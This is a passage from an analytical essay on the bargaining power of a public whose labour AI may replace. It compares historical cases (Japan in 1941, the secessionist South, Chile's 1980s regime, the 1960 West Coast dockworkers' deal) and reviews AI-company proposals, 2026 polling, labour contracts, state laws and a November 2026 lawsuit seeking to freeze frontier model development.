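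Treisman counts as a mistake any choice that gave a ruler worse odds than another feasible one, even if the ruler reasoned well from false information. With hindsight, a historian can find such a choice in the fall of almost any government. A second reader who classified 14 of the cases also found mistakes in 12 of them, so the judgements are at least repeatable. But because Treisman studied only countries that democratized, he can't show that rulers who kept their power made fewer mistakes.

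Many of these mistakes mattered only because the public was already pressing for change. For example, refusing a timely compromise contributed to 13% of cases, and violence that provoked more protest contributed to 22%. For a public that is losing its leverage, this strengthens the case for pressure and weakens the case for careful timing, since people can organize in advance but can't know when a ruler will blunder.

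The public might also have fewer mistakes by rulers to exploit in future. The most common mistake, made in 26% of cases, was alienating the army or the security services. A ruler who used machines in place of soldiers and police would have less to fear from alienating them.

### Divided elites, armies and the middle class

Elites often had reasons besides fear of revolution to extend the vote. The Whigs had wanted to enfranchise property owners and give seats to the new industrial cities long before the Swing riots, partly because they expected those voters to support them. In 1884 the Liberal politician Joseph Chamberlain believed that giving the vote to rural householders would win his party the next election. Treisman judges that both party calculation and fear probably motivated the 1884 reform, since demonstrations in the countryside had alarmed some members of Parliament.

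The economist Roger Congleton, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, doubts that revolt was the main cause of voting reform anywhere. He points out that governments nearly always passed these reforms under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. The first point is weak evidence against fear, because frightened governments can also follow constitutional rules. The failed demonstrations are a better objection. Aidt and colleagues accept that a shock may produce reform only where slower changes, such as industrialization, have already brought a country close to it.

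An older view, held by writers from Marx to the sociologist Barrington Moore, is that parliamentary government arose because a rising middle class overthrew or weakened the landed aristocracy. Aidt and Jensen's data give this limited support. Education and the growth of cities had no clear effect on the franchise, and income was related only to the timing of reforms. But these are rough measures of the middle class's strength, and that class gained the most from Britain's 1832 Reform Act.

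States may also have extended the vote because they needed soldiers. In Aidt and Jensen's data, war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men with the vote, though it did not clearly affect when major reforms happened. Treisman finds few rulers who extended the vote to recruit or reward soldiers. More often, the vote expanded because defeat discredited a government or the victors imposed new institutions.

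A public losing its economic leverage could still gain from a divided elite, because parties competing for office need votes, even from people whose work nobody needs. But this helps only people who can already vote, or whose support a party would expect if they could. It also requires the losing side to respect election results.

### Whether the votes lasted

The vote can work as a commitment only if it outlasts the unrest that won it. Aidt and Jensen's list of reforms and reversals provides mixed evidence that it does. Seven of their twelve western European countries, including Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, never took voting rights away between 1820 and 1938. The other five did, at least for a time. So did eight of the ten other countries on the list, most of them in southern and eastern Europe.

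Governments quickly reversed some of the reforms they had made out of fear, so these concessions were no more durable than the promises they were supposed to improve on. Russia extended the vote in 1906, after the revolution of the previous year, and cut it back in 1907. Spain's reform of 1820 lasted three years. France gave all men the vote in 1848, but Aidt and Jensen treat that reform as having no effect from 1852 to 1869, under the Second Empire. When they excluded reforms that governments reversed within ten years, revolutions abroad still made reform more likely, but by less.

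Even where people kept the vote, it often gave them little power at first. Elites kept control of upper chambers that could block new laws, and open voting let landlords and employers see how people voted. Britain did not introduce the secret ballot until 1872.

The vote may have survived in Britain partly because it helped people organize. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that petitioning increased in areas that gained representation in 1832, partly because civil society there became more active. This left the new voters and their neighbours better placed to defend what they had won and ask for more.

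The new voters were also becoming more useful to the people who had given them the vote. Over the following century, factories needed more workers and governments needed larger armies. We therefore can't tell from these countries whether the vote would have lasted if employers and governments had stopped needing the voters.

The labourers who broke threshing machines came closest to being a public losing its leverage, since machines were taking over part of their work. Their riots probably helped reformers win some seats, but the Reform Act of 1832 did not give the labourers the vote. Rural householders got it only in 1884, when the governing party expected to gain from their votes.

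## Case histories of groups that acted before losing power

The labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 had no union to bargain over the machines for them. Dockworkers on the American West Coast had one, and in 1960 they agreed to accept machines in return for $29 million and a ban on layoffs. Other groups that saw their power slipping took more drastic action. The American slaveholding states seceded in 1860–61 and Japan's leaders went to war in 1941, and both lost nearly everything they had acted to keep. Chile's military rulers rewrote the constitution before they left power, and they, like the dockworkers, kept much of what they wanted to protect for decades.

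### Japan in 1941

By 1941 Japan had been at war in China for four years, and it bought most of its oil from the United States. That summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the Roosevelt administration cut off the oil, and Britain and the Netherlands joined the embargo. According to Defense Media Network, Japanese leaders had calculated that their country faced economic ruin within two years. Congress had also voted in 1940 to expand the American fleet enormously, and Japanese planners expected their own navy to fall from about 70% of the American navy's strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

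The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* describes the terms each side offered. Japan would begin to leave Indochina if the United States restored trade and let Japan settle its war with China on its own terms. The United States would lift the sanctions if Japan left both China and Indochina and reconsidered its alliance with Germany. Japan had also tried to buy oil from the Dutch East Indies. In *Japan's target*, the historian Akira Iriye says the Dutch refused throughout 1941, under British and American pressure.

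This was partly a commitment problem. If Japan had given up China, it would have been weaker and still dependent on American oil, and nothing could have stopped Washington from cutting off the oil again to demand more. But a simpler explanation for the refusal is that Japan's leaders, above all the army, wanted to keep what they had conquered. They would probably have rejected the American terms even if they had fully trusted the promise. Washington had its own reason to reject Japan's terms. The National Interest's *How Imperial Japan's War on China Led to War with America* points out that a compromise might have averted the Pacific war, but only by allowing a brutal occupation of China to continue.

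Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War* recounts that an Imperial Conference on 5 November 1941 set an early December deadline for diplomacy, and that the emperor approved war on 1 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later and went on to seize the Dutch oilfields. The United States had twice Japan's population, five times its steel production and seventeen times its national income, according to The National Interest's *To Get Oil for Its Empire, Imperial Japan was Willing to Commit Suicide* (2021). Japan's victories lasted six months, until the American navy sank four of its carriers at Midway in June 1942, and by 1945 it had lost its empire.

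Iriye thinks that an attack on the Dutch colonies alone might have made some sense "in pure logic", since it was uncertain whether Britain or the United States would have fought for them. Japan's leaders took the larger risk of attacking the United States as well because they thought war with it was coming anyway. American officials meant the oil embargo to restrain Japan, but it gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because a decline that might have taken years would now come as soon as the oil ran out. A rising party that puts pressure on its rival can provoke the preventive action it hopes to deter.

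### The slaveholding states in 1860 and 1861

Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860 without carrying a single slave state. His Republican party promised to keep slavery out of the western territories but did not propose to abolish it where it existed. But each new free state would add votes against the slaveholders in Congress, and a Republican president would appoint the judges and federal officials who worked in the South. Slaveholders could foresee their decline, though they could not have said when it would happen.

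The outgoing president, James Buchanan, asked Congress for a constitutional guarantee to reassure the slave states. According to OLLI-DC, the House rejected 57 other drafts before approving one by Thomas Corwin of Ohio by 133 votes to 65. That was one vote more than the required two-thirds. The Corwin Amendment, whose text the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reproduces, barred any future amendment that would let Congress "abolish or interfere" with slavery inside a state. It passed the Senate only hours before Lincoln's inauguration, according to Magness's *Abraham Lincoln and the Corwin Amendment*. Lincoln opposed slavery on moral grounds but raised no objection to the amendment in his inaugural address.

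By then seven states had already seceded, and they refused to consider the amendment, according to Contextus' *Corwin Amendment (1861)*. Four more left after Congress passed it, but only once fighting broke out at Fort Sumter in April. Because most of the seceding states left before Congress had agreed on anything, it is not quite right to say that the South seceded in spite of this guarantee. Civil War News' *Abraham Lincoln, Emancipation and the Corwin Amendment* presents the offer mainly as an attempt to keep the border states in the Union.

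The guarantee also addressed a distant danger. An amendment to the Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so if all 15 slave states had opposed abolition, passing it would have required 45 free states in a Union of 60. There were 34 states in early 1861, and there are only 50 today. Delaware and Maryland, where slavery was shrinking, might not have held out, but even so, abolition by amendment was probably decades away.

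Secessionists complained of a much more immediate threat. *The Fallacy of the Corwin Amendment*, a post on a Civil War forum, quotes the Texas declaration of secession, which accused the incoming leaders of scheming for "the ruin of the slave-holding States". The post argues that such fears concerned powers the Republicans would hold at once, which the amendment left untouched. The amendment also did nothing about the territories, an issue on which the Republicans would not compromise.

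The amendment's supporters meant it to be permanent. DocsTeach explains that Corwin wanted to make it unamendable, though members of Congress argued over whether one amendment could limit later ones. Slaveholders had good reason to doubt that it would last, because future presidents, judges and legislatures would have to enforce it, and the free states would choose more and more of them. Ohio ratified the amendment and then withdrew its ratification three years later, according to The Gettysburg Compiler's *The Corwin Amendment* (2017). The war had changed many minds by then, so the reversal does not show what Ohio would have done in peacetime.

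Secession brought on the war that ended slavery in 1865. If the slaveholders had stayed in the Union, they might have kept slavery for decades. The nearly four million enslaved people had no say in the offer or the refusal, and they benefited when the bargain failed, which shows that locking in a group's power can be a disaster for the people under it.

### Chile's military regime, 1980 to 1990

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in 1973. In 1980 his regime adopted a constitution that set a timetable for a return to elections, beginning with a vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should serve another eight years. Pinochet was the candidate and expected to win, but 55% of voters rejected him. That made the opposition likely to win the election of December 1989 and take office the following March. The regime therefore had about seventeen months in which it knew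 it would probably lose the presidency but could still change the rules.

The opposition could promise to be moderate, but not that every later government would leave alone the officers who had tortured and killed opponents, or the businessmen who had bought state companies cheaply. The regime could write its own protections, so it did not need such a promise. Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, argue that outgoing rulers often do this, and that many democracies favour the old elite because the old elite designed them. *Why elites sometimes undo their own constitutional privileges*, by Rojas, Menaldo and Albertus, counts 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, the new democracy inherited its constitution from the authoritarian regime.

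Chile's 1980 constitution gave the armed forces considerable independence. A president could not dismiss their commanders without permission from a security council on which the military and police held four of the six seats. A tenth of the country's copper revenue went straight to the military budget. An amnesty covered political crimes committed between 1973 and 1978. Nine senators would be unelected, and former presidents, including Pinochet, would have Senate seats for life.

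After losing the vote, Pinochet's regime cut the next president's term from eight years to four and removed the president's power to dissolve the lower house. The regime had written both provisions itself, and they had seemed useful when Pinochet expected to be president. It also introduced rules that kept the military budget from falling behind inflation.

Historians disagree about how one-sided these changes were. Albertus and Menaldo think the regime dictated them, although they accept that experts from both sides took part. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) describes closed-door bargaining among elites. *For a Few Senators More* (Uggla, 2018) finds that the reforms removed some of the most blatantly authoritarian provisions but kept others that later constrained the new democracy. These accounts are compatible if the opposition accepted a flawed settlement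 because the alternative was to leave the original text in place. That text, for example, required some amendments to pass two successive congresses, a rule the reforms dropped.

The electoral system was the regime's cleverest protection. Its designers knew from the 1988 vote that the right could count on a third to a half of voters in most districts. They gave each district two seats and let a list take both only if it won more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. If the centre-left won 60% and the right 35%, each got one seat. In 2001 the right won 39.1% of the vote and 47.5% of the seats in the lower house.

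Appointed senators made the constitution hard to change. The Senate now had 38 elected members and nine appointed ones, and some amendments needed two-thirds of the chamber, or 32 of 47 votes. If the nine voted together, the right needed only seven elected senators to block such an amendment. Governments elected after 1990 tried to remove what Vergara, in *The Battle for Chile's Constitution*, calls "authoritarian enclaves", but the most important survived for years.

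| Protection | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Pinochet's command of the army | He kept it until 1998 |
| Appointed and lifetime senators | Abolished in 2005 |
| Commanders safe from dismissal by the president | Abolished in 2005 |
| Electoral system favouring the second-largest list | Replaced in 2015, first used in the 2017 election |
| The constitution itself | Much amended; voters chose to replace it in 2020 but rejected new drafts in 2022 and 2023 |

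Chile's right agreed to abolish the appointed Senate seats when they stopped being useful to it. Three centre-left presidents in a row had begun to fill the seats with their own choices, and the right expected to lose control of them. In return, it got stronger powers for the congressional minority and the constitutional court. Pinochet's troubles also made the deal easier. British police had arrested him in London in 1998 at Spain's request, and his allies were distancing themselves from him by the time he died, unconvicted, in 2006.

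The settlement worked well for the people who designed it. Albertus and Menaldo traced the regime's senior officials and found that most avoided punishment. The heaviest sentence was four years, for corruption, in 2015. Albertus and Menaldo also credit the constitution with keeping taxes low and inequality high, but this is harder to establish, because elected governments might have kept many of the same economic policies without it while the economy was growing.

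These protections had legal force, and the army and right-wing parties defended them. The army kept its weapons and its commander, and the parties kept winning more than a third of the vote.

### The West Coast dockworkers in 1960

In the 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had considerable control over how its members loaded ships. Each ship's hold usually had eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked. Cargo that arrived on one pallet had to be moved to another on the pier before it could be loaded. Employers wanted to end these practices and bring in machines, and since the early 1950s they had offered to share the savings. The union studied the question for years and accepted in stages. In 1959 it agreed to labour-saving devices in return for a first payment of $1.5 million, while the two sides negotiated a more permanent agreement.

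The longshore union and the employers signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960, which let employers change methods, bring in machinery and stop hiring men they did not need. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes the parties' description of the exchange, in which owners were "freed of restrictions on the introduction of labor-saving devices" and workers received protection against the effects of the machines.

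The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) committed employers to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including an earlier $1.5 million. The money would guarantee weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work, but not if trade slumped. It would also pay for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. The settlement also prohibited layoffs caused by automation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966).

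The sum was modest. Divided among the 16,428 people who worked under the union's coast agreements in 1958, it was about $320 a year each, or 114 hours' pay at the basic rate of $2.82. The guarantee was also capped, because benefits would shrink in proportion if the money ran short.

But the promise was unusually easy to believe. The employers paid into a fund that they and the union managed together, and an arbitrator settled disputes. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, almost exactly one day's share of $5 million. The agreement ran only until July 1966, when the employers would need the union's consent again and the dockworkers could expect to still have the power to strike.

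At first the machines eliminated less work than the union had feared. In 1966 it distributed about $10.7 million in unspent money from the fund, or about $1,223 to each of 8,726 longshoremen. The renewed agreement provided another $34.5 million over five years and raised the retirement lump sum from $7,920 to $13,000. The 1977 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology*, the source of these figures, also reports that shipping containers pushed productivity up sharply in the late 1960s and that by 1975 the workforce had fallen 31%, to 11,401. The two sides softened much of the impact by restricting hiring.

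In 1971 the dockworkers went on strike, chiefly over who would pack and unpack the containers. They closed the Pacific ports for 134 days and won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours for probationary ones. But a third party can undo a bargain between two others, and here the state undid parts of this one. Employers had agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled it illegal. A government board also cut the first wage rise from 72 cents an hour to 42, according to a 1974 supplement by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

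The pay guarantee still exists. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* states that robots and other technologies will replace some equipment operators, and it assigns maintenance of the new machines to union members. The association's *Contract Highlights* reports that full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024. That is the employers' figure, from a page that advertises how well they pay, and it excludes part-time and unregistered workers.

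Containers may even have increased the remaining dockworkers' leverage. Fewer people now handle far more cargo, so each of them can delay more of it.

### How far a public resembles these groups

| Group | Organization | Could it see the decline coming? | Did it control something the other side needed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's leaders | A small government, split between army and navy | Yes, in months of oil | No |
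| Slaveholding states | State governments that could call conventions quickly | In outline, without a date | Hardly; buyers of cotton had stocks and other suppliers |
| Chile's regime | A junta with a disciplined army | Yes, after October 1988 | Yes, its agreement to leave peacefully |
| West Coast dockworkers | One union for the whole coast, about 16,000 workers | Yes, though not how fast containers would spread | Yes, the movement of cargo |

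All four groups could make a decision and carry it out, so organization does not explain why two succeeded and two failed. The clearest difference, shown in the last column, is how much others needed what the group could withhold. Chile's opposition needed the generals to give up power peacefully, and shipowners lose money every day a ship sits idle. The United States could do without Japan's goodwill, and Britain did not intervene to protect its cotton supply, as the South had hoped it would.

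A group with something to trade can bargain, while one with nothing may fight because it has no better choice, so these cases don't show that bargaining works and fighting doesn't. The groups also wanted different things. Shipowners could pay the dockworkers out of the savings from the machines, but no payment would have persuaded Washington to accept the conquest of China.

These four cases also cannot show how often groups act before losing power, since they were chosen because the groups did act. Quek's experiments and the counts of preventive wars have faults, but they include parties that did not act.

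A general public lacks most of the advantages these groups had. Its members disagree about whether they are losing power, and elections let them decide together only every few years, on many questions at once. Together they supply nearly all the work, taxes and votes that a country runs on, but they cannot all withhold them on a chosen day, as the dockworkers could with their labour.

The few workers who could still halt an economy are in a position much like the dockworkers', and they might use that power to make a deal like the 1960 agreement, which would leave out most of the public. That agreement protected workers who were already fully registered, but it gave probationary workers no share of the fund and gave nothing to people who might have been hired later. Five thousand jobs disappeared within seventeen years without the employers having to break their promise.

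The Chilean route looks more open to a public, since voters in a democracy can entrench protections while their votes still count. Chile's generals lacked a majority and had to design an electoral system to compensate, which a public would not need to do. But the generals also kept control of the army for eight years after they gave up the presidency. To enforce similar guarantees, a public would have to rely on soldiers, police and judges who answered to someone else.

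## What companies and publics have offered and demanded since 2025

AI companies have begun to offer the public a share of their gains before any union or government has forced them to. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested public investment funds, taxes on computing power, and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation. In April 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a 32-hour week at full pay, a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a tax on robots. Andrew Hall's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) describes both packages and argues that neither will work as a settlement.

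Most of these ideas would need legislation, so the policy papers alone give nobody a claim to any money. The companies' willingness to accept limits also doesn't bind them without legislation. Some of their leaders want development to slow down so that regulation can catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump has resisted this because he fears China would gain an advantage. A company that slowed down alone would also lose ground to its competitors, so the companies have a commitment problem among themselves.

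Some governments have already adopted measures, and Ramamurti describes several in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*. Singapore gives every adult credits to spend on training. Norwegian unions have supported automation in exchange for guarantees about retraining, wages or new jobs. The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems for hiring, assessing or dismissing workers as high-risk and will require human oversight of them.

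| Offer | Form so far | What keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for funds, taxes and aid | Statement | Nothing until a legislature acts |
| Company leaders' support for a slowdown | Statement | Their reputation |
| Singapore's training credits | Revocable transfer | The government's budget decisions |
| Norwegian guarantees in return for automation | Contract | The unions' strength when it comes up for renewal |
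| EU rules on high-risk workplace AI | Law | Legislators, who can amend it |

None of these is an entrenched protection. A wealth fund could become one if each citizen owned shares that the government could not sell or take back. A fund under the finance ministry's control would be much easier to empty.

### Hall's case against settlements from above

Hall argues that people usually win social contracts by fighting for them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while sit-down strikers, the Townsend movement and the politician Huey Long were threatening something more radical. Britain built its postwar welfare state after a war that had mobilized its workers. By contrast, AI companies are making an offer to a public that hasn't yet decided what it wants. People may accept the offer and ask for more, or they may reject it because the companies that caused the disruption also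 wrote the terms.

Hall also expects the offers to look small if many people lose their jobs. Voters might then demand bans on AI in some industries, a worker veto over automation, and taxes about ten times as aggressive as any the companies have suggested.

The historical cases support only part of this argument. Chile's generals wrote their own constitutional protections, and some lasted for decades because the army and right-wing parties defended them. Who writes a settlement matters less than whether the people it benefits can defend it later. Hall makes this point too, saying that the companies' plans lack a coalition to enforce them.

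Hall's timetable is harder to reconcile with the commitment models. He expects a real backlash once unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and people blame AI. By recent estimates, the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment. The Republicans could lose two points if unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election, which Hall notes would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates also come from ordinary downturns, when output usually falls along with employment, whereas AI might raise output while destroying jobs.

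In Hall's account, job losses make the public more powerful, while in the commitment models they make it weaker. Both can be right, because someone who loses a job can no longer strike but can still vote. The public may therefore lose its ability to win terms through strikes while its ability to win them through elections is still growing. Waiting to win terms through elections is safe only if elections continue to decide who governs.

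### Promises that depend on job losses

Hall proposes that AI companies commit in advance to sharing profits and compensating people for lost jobs, rather than reach a settlement now. The commitments would take effect automatically if measured unemployment reached a set level, and the companies would owe nothing otherwise. This could help when the two sides disagree about how many jobs will be lost. A company that expects few losses gives up little by making the promise, and a public that expects heavy losses gets a kind of insurance.

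But the payment would come due when workers had the least power to enforce it, so a voluntary pledge would not be enough. Workers would need a law or contract that courts could still enforce, or the companies would have to hand shares to an independent trustee beforehand.

The size of the rise in unemployment that triggers payments also matters. Hall forecasts that a backlash would start after a rise of two percentage points. He does not propose this as the trigger for payments, but it shows how such a rule could fail. In a survey he cites, economists expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. If unemployment started at 4%, a two-point trigger would be reached only in the rapid scenario.

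The unemployment trigger might not be reached even after heavy job losses, because official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose that of every 100 people in the workforce, 96 have jobs and 4 are looking for one. If AI eliminates eight of those jobs and seven of the people who held them give up looking, unemployment rises only from 4% to about 5.4%, and the companies owe nothing. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would catch these losses, though an ageing population would also lower that share.

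A rule that counted only job losses caused by AI would let companies dispute which losses AI caused, while one that counted all losses would make them pay for ordinary recessions. Hall thinks nobody can yet measure AI's share of job losses precisely, and wants companies and the government to collect better data.

In *The Backlash That Hasn't Arrived...Yet*, Saunders accepts most of Hall's plan but doubts that the companies are reliable sources. Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude, which also helps it look like the responsible company. Saunders cites *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI has held back internal research, including work on long-run economic forecasting. Saunders also says that much of what the American government learns about AI goes to officials in trade, defence and intelligence rather than to any body that could bargain for people who lose their jobs.

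### What people tell pollsters

In a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In another September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

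In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI systems acting on their own (33%).

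AI ranks much lower when people have to weigh it against other issues.

| Question | Who answered, in 2026 | AI | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which issues are among the most important for your vote? | 1,119 adults, 8–12 October | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| What one issue would you most like candidates for Congress to talk about? | 2,779 registered voters, 6–12 July | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
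| Which three issues will matter most to voters? | Senior congressional staff, April | 6%, including data centres | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |

The first result comes from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), and the second from *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). Much of the gap between them probably comes from the wording, since people could name many issues in the October poll but had to come up with a single issue themselves in July. The staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) were guessing what voters cared about, but their guesses matter because staff help decide what Congress works on.

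On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Some voters who fear AI may have had it in mind when they chose, since AI could affect both their jobs and who holds power.

Voters who do put AI first have no obvious party to support, which weakens their votes as leverage. In the September poll that Labow reports, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Daniller and colleagues found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI.

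These questions cover speed, safety, jobs and trust, but not whether people expect to lose bargaining power. Someone could want AI to slow down because they worry about cyberattacks, without ever having thought about leverage. The polls therefore show that many people might support preventive action, but not that they have the motive the theory describes.

### What workers, legislators and campaigners have done

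The clearest binding terms so far are in a contract that American screenwriters won by striking in 2023. According to Ramamurti, studios must disclose their use of AI, cannot use it to create original material in place of human writers, and cannot require writers to use it. Like the dockworkers' agreement of 1960, the contract expires. The writers will keep these terms as long as studios would lose money in another strike. If AI could write shows that audiences liked as much, the studios could let the terms lapse at the next renewal.

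Few other workers can copy them, because only 6% of American private-sector workers belong to unions and membership is especially low in the industries most exposed to AI. Ramamurti suggests bargaining across whole industries instead, partly on the model of California's Fast Food Council, where representatives of workers and employers can set binding standards. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes legally requiring employers to inform and consult workers before introducing AI, and giving workers seats on company boards.

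These proposals would give workers a formal role that does not depend on being able to strike. The value of that role would depend on its powers. An employer can consult its staff and then replace them anyway, and directors chosen by workers can be outvoted. A right to refuse consent would protect workers better, if courts kept enforcing it.

American legislators have mostly worked on narrower problems. Hall collected state bills on AI from the previous three years and found that most dealt with matters such as child safety and schools. The bills about work mainly restricted how employers could monitor staff or let software decide whom to hire and fire. As of May 2026, Hall had found no state or federal bill to prepare for job losses on the scale company leaders were predicting.

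Even modest laws can fail early. Colorado passed a law to protect people from AI systems that make important decisions about them, including decisions about jobs. Ramamurti recounts that businesses opposed it, a court blocked it before it took effect, and the state began to consider a weaker replacement. This happened too early to show whether the law would have lasted once the public lost its leverage.

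Opposition to data centres has been louder. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October. Sixty-one percent said they disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and 8% said they liked such officials. Hall cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argues that this opposition has more to do with people not wanting large buildings nearby than with AI.

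Planning permission gives towns leverage because AI needs land and electricity. Refusing a data centre gains a town only a delay, since the company can build somewhere else, but the town could instead approve it in return for a share of the revenue or a guaranteed payment. It would have to get this in writing before construction, because afterwards it would have much less to withhold.

The most ambitious action is a lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026, in which Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups accuse the companies of following an "unlawful path to disaster" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and cites the companies' own warnings about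 their technology. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include developing AI that improves itself. No court had ruled on the lawsuit by 13 November.

The suit avoids the free-rider problem because four organizations can go to court without millions of people having to join them. The halt they seek is unusual because it would preserve people's leverage, whereas a contract or a tax trades leverage for some benefit. Employers would still need people for whatever AI could not yet do. A halt also preserves leverage in Mohseni's model, where it always works.

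A court order would be less reliable. It would bind five companies but not developers in China, and existing models could keep spreading through the economy. Higher courts could overturn the order, and California's legislature could change the law behind it. The complaint is also about dangerous products, not about who shares the income, so if the companies satisfied the court that their systems were safe, they could resume work without promising the public anything.

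Elections may lead to AI regulation. Swenson notes that Congress has so far not regulated AI, but that the Democrats who won it back in November stress the need to do so. Any law they pass would outlast a wave of public concern, though a later Congress could repeal it.

### Why holding back may be reasonable

Americans may be asking for little because they have lost little so far. In May 2026 Hall found hardly any sign of AI in the employment figures. Recent graduates were more likely than other workers to be unemployed, but that had been true since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. Saunders cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will meaningfully affect only about 5% of the economy over a decade, but notes that critics think Acemoglu's method underestimates how firms will adapt.

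*AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that experts' forecasts of which jobs are at risk also vary widely, and suggests that this may be why public opinion is unsettled. It also finds that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact. In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The paper notes that answers depend on how surveys frame the question.

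People who lose their jobs may also find new ones. The economist Alex Imas, whose argument Saunders summarizes, expects that as AI makes many things cheaper, people will spend more on services they want a human to provide, such as care, mentoring and in-person teaching. Workers in those jobs would keep some leverage.

A public that acts early may demand the wrong thing because it doesn't know what is coming. Hall recalls that in the 1960s educated people were certain that a "population bomb" would be a defining problem of their time, and they were wrong. Americans can still vote out a Congress and take companies to court, as they did in November 2026. If they expect to keep those powers, they can reasonably wait for better evidence.

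How much evidence the public needs before acting depends on how it expects to fare later. In the earlier example of a shift that might never come, the threshold for acting was 78% for a party that expected good terms afterwards and 15% for one that did not. Americans' distrust of AI executives is a reason to use a threshold closer to 15%, but they may still expect an elected government to make the companies share.

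In early 2025, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that jobs could come to dominate the politics of AI, and that parties might act even before losses were widespread. By late 2026 people often named jobs as a worry, but the largest lawsuit was about safety and the loudest local campaigns were about data centres. Leicht may have been wrong, but jobs may still come to dominate, which is also a reason not to read too much into the present calm.

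It is not yet clear from the record since 2025 whether the public is being patient or missing its chance. In either case, people would worry about AI, rank it below the cost of living and win few binding terms. The same would be true if people wanted to act but each was waiting for the others. Pollsters could narrow this down by asking people whether they expect to have as much say over AI in ten years as they have now, and whether they would join a strike if their colleagues did. If job losses mount and people begin to demand more, whether they waited too long will depend on whether strikes and votes can still win what they could have won in 2026.
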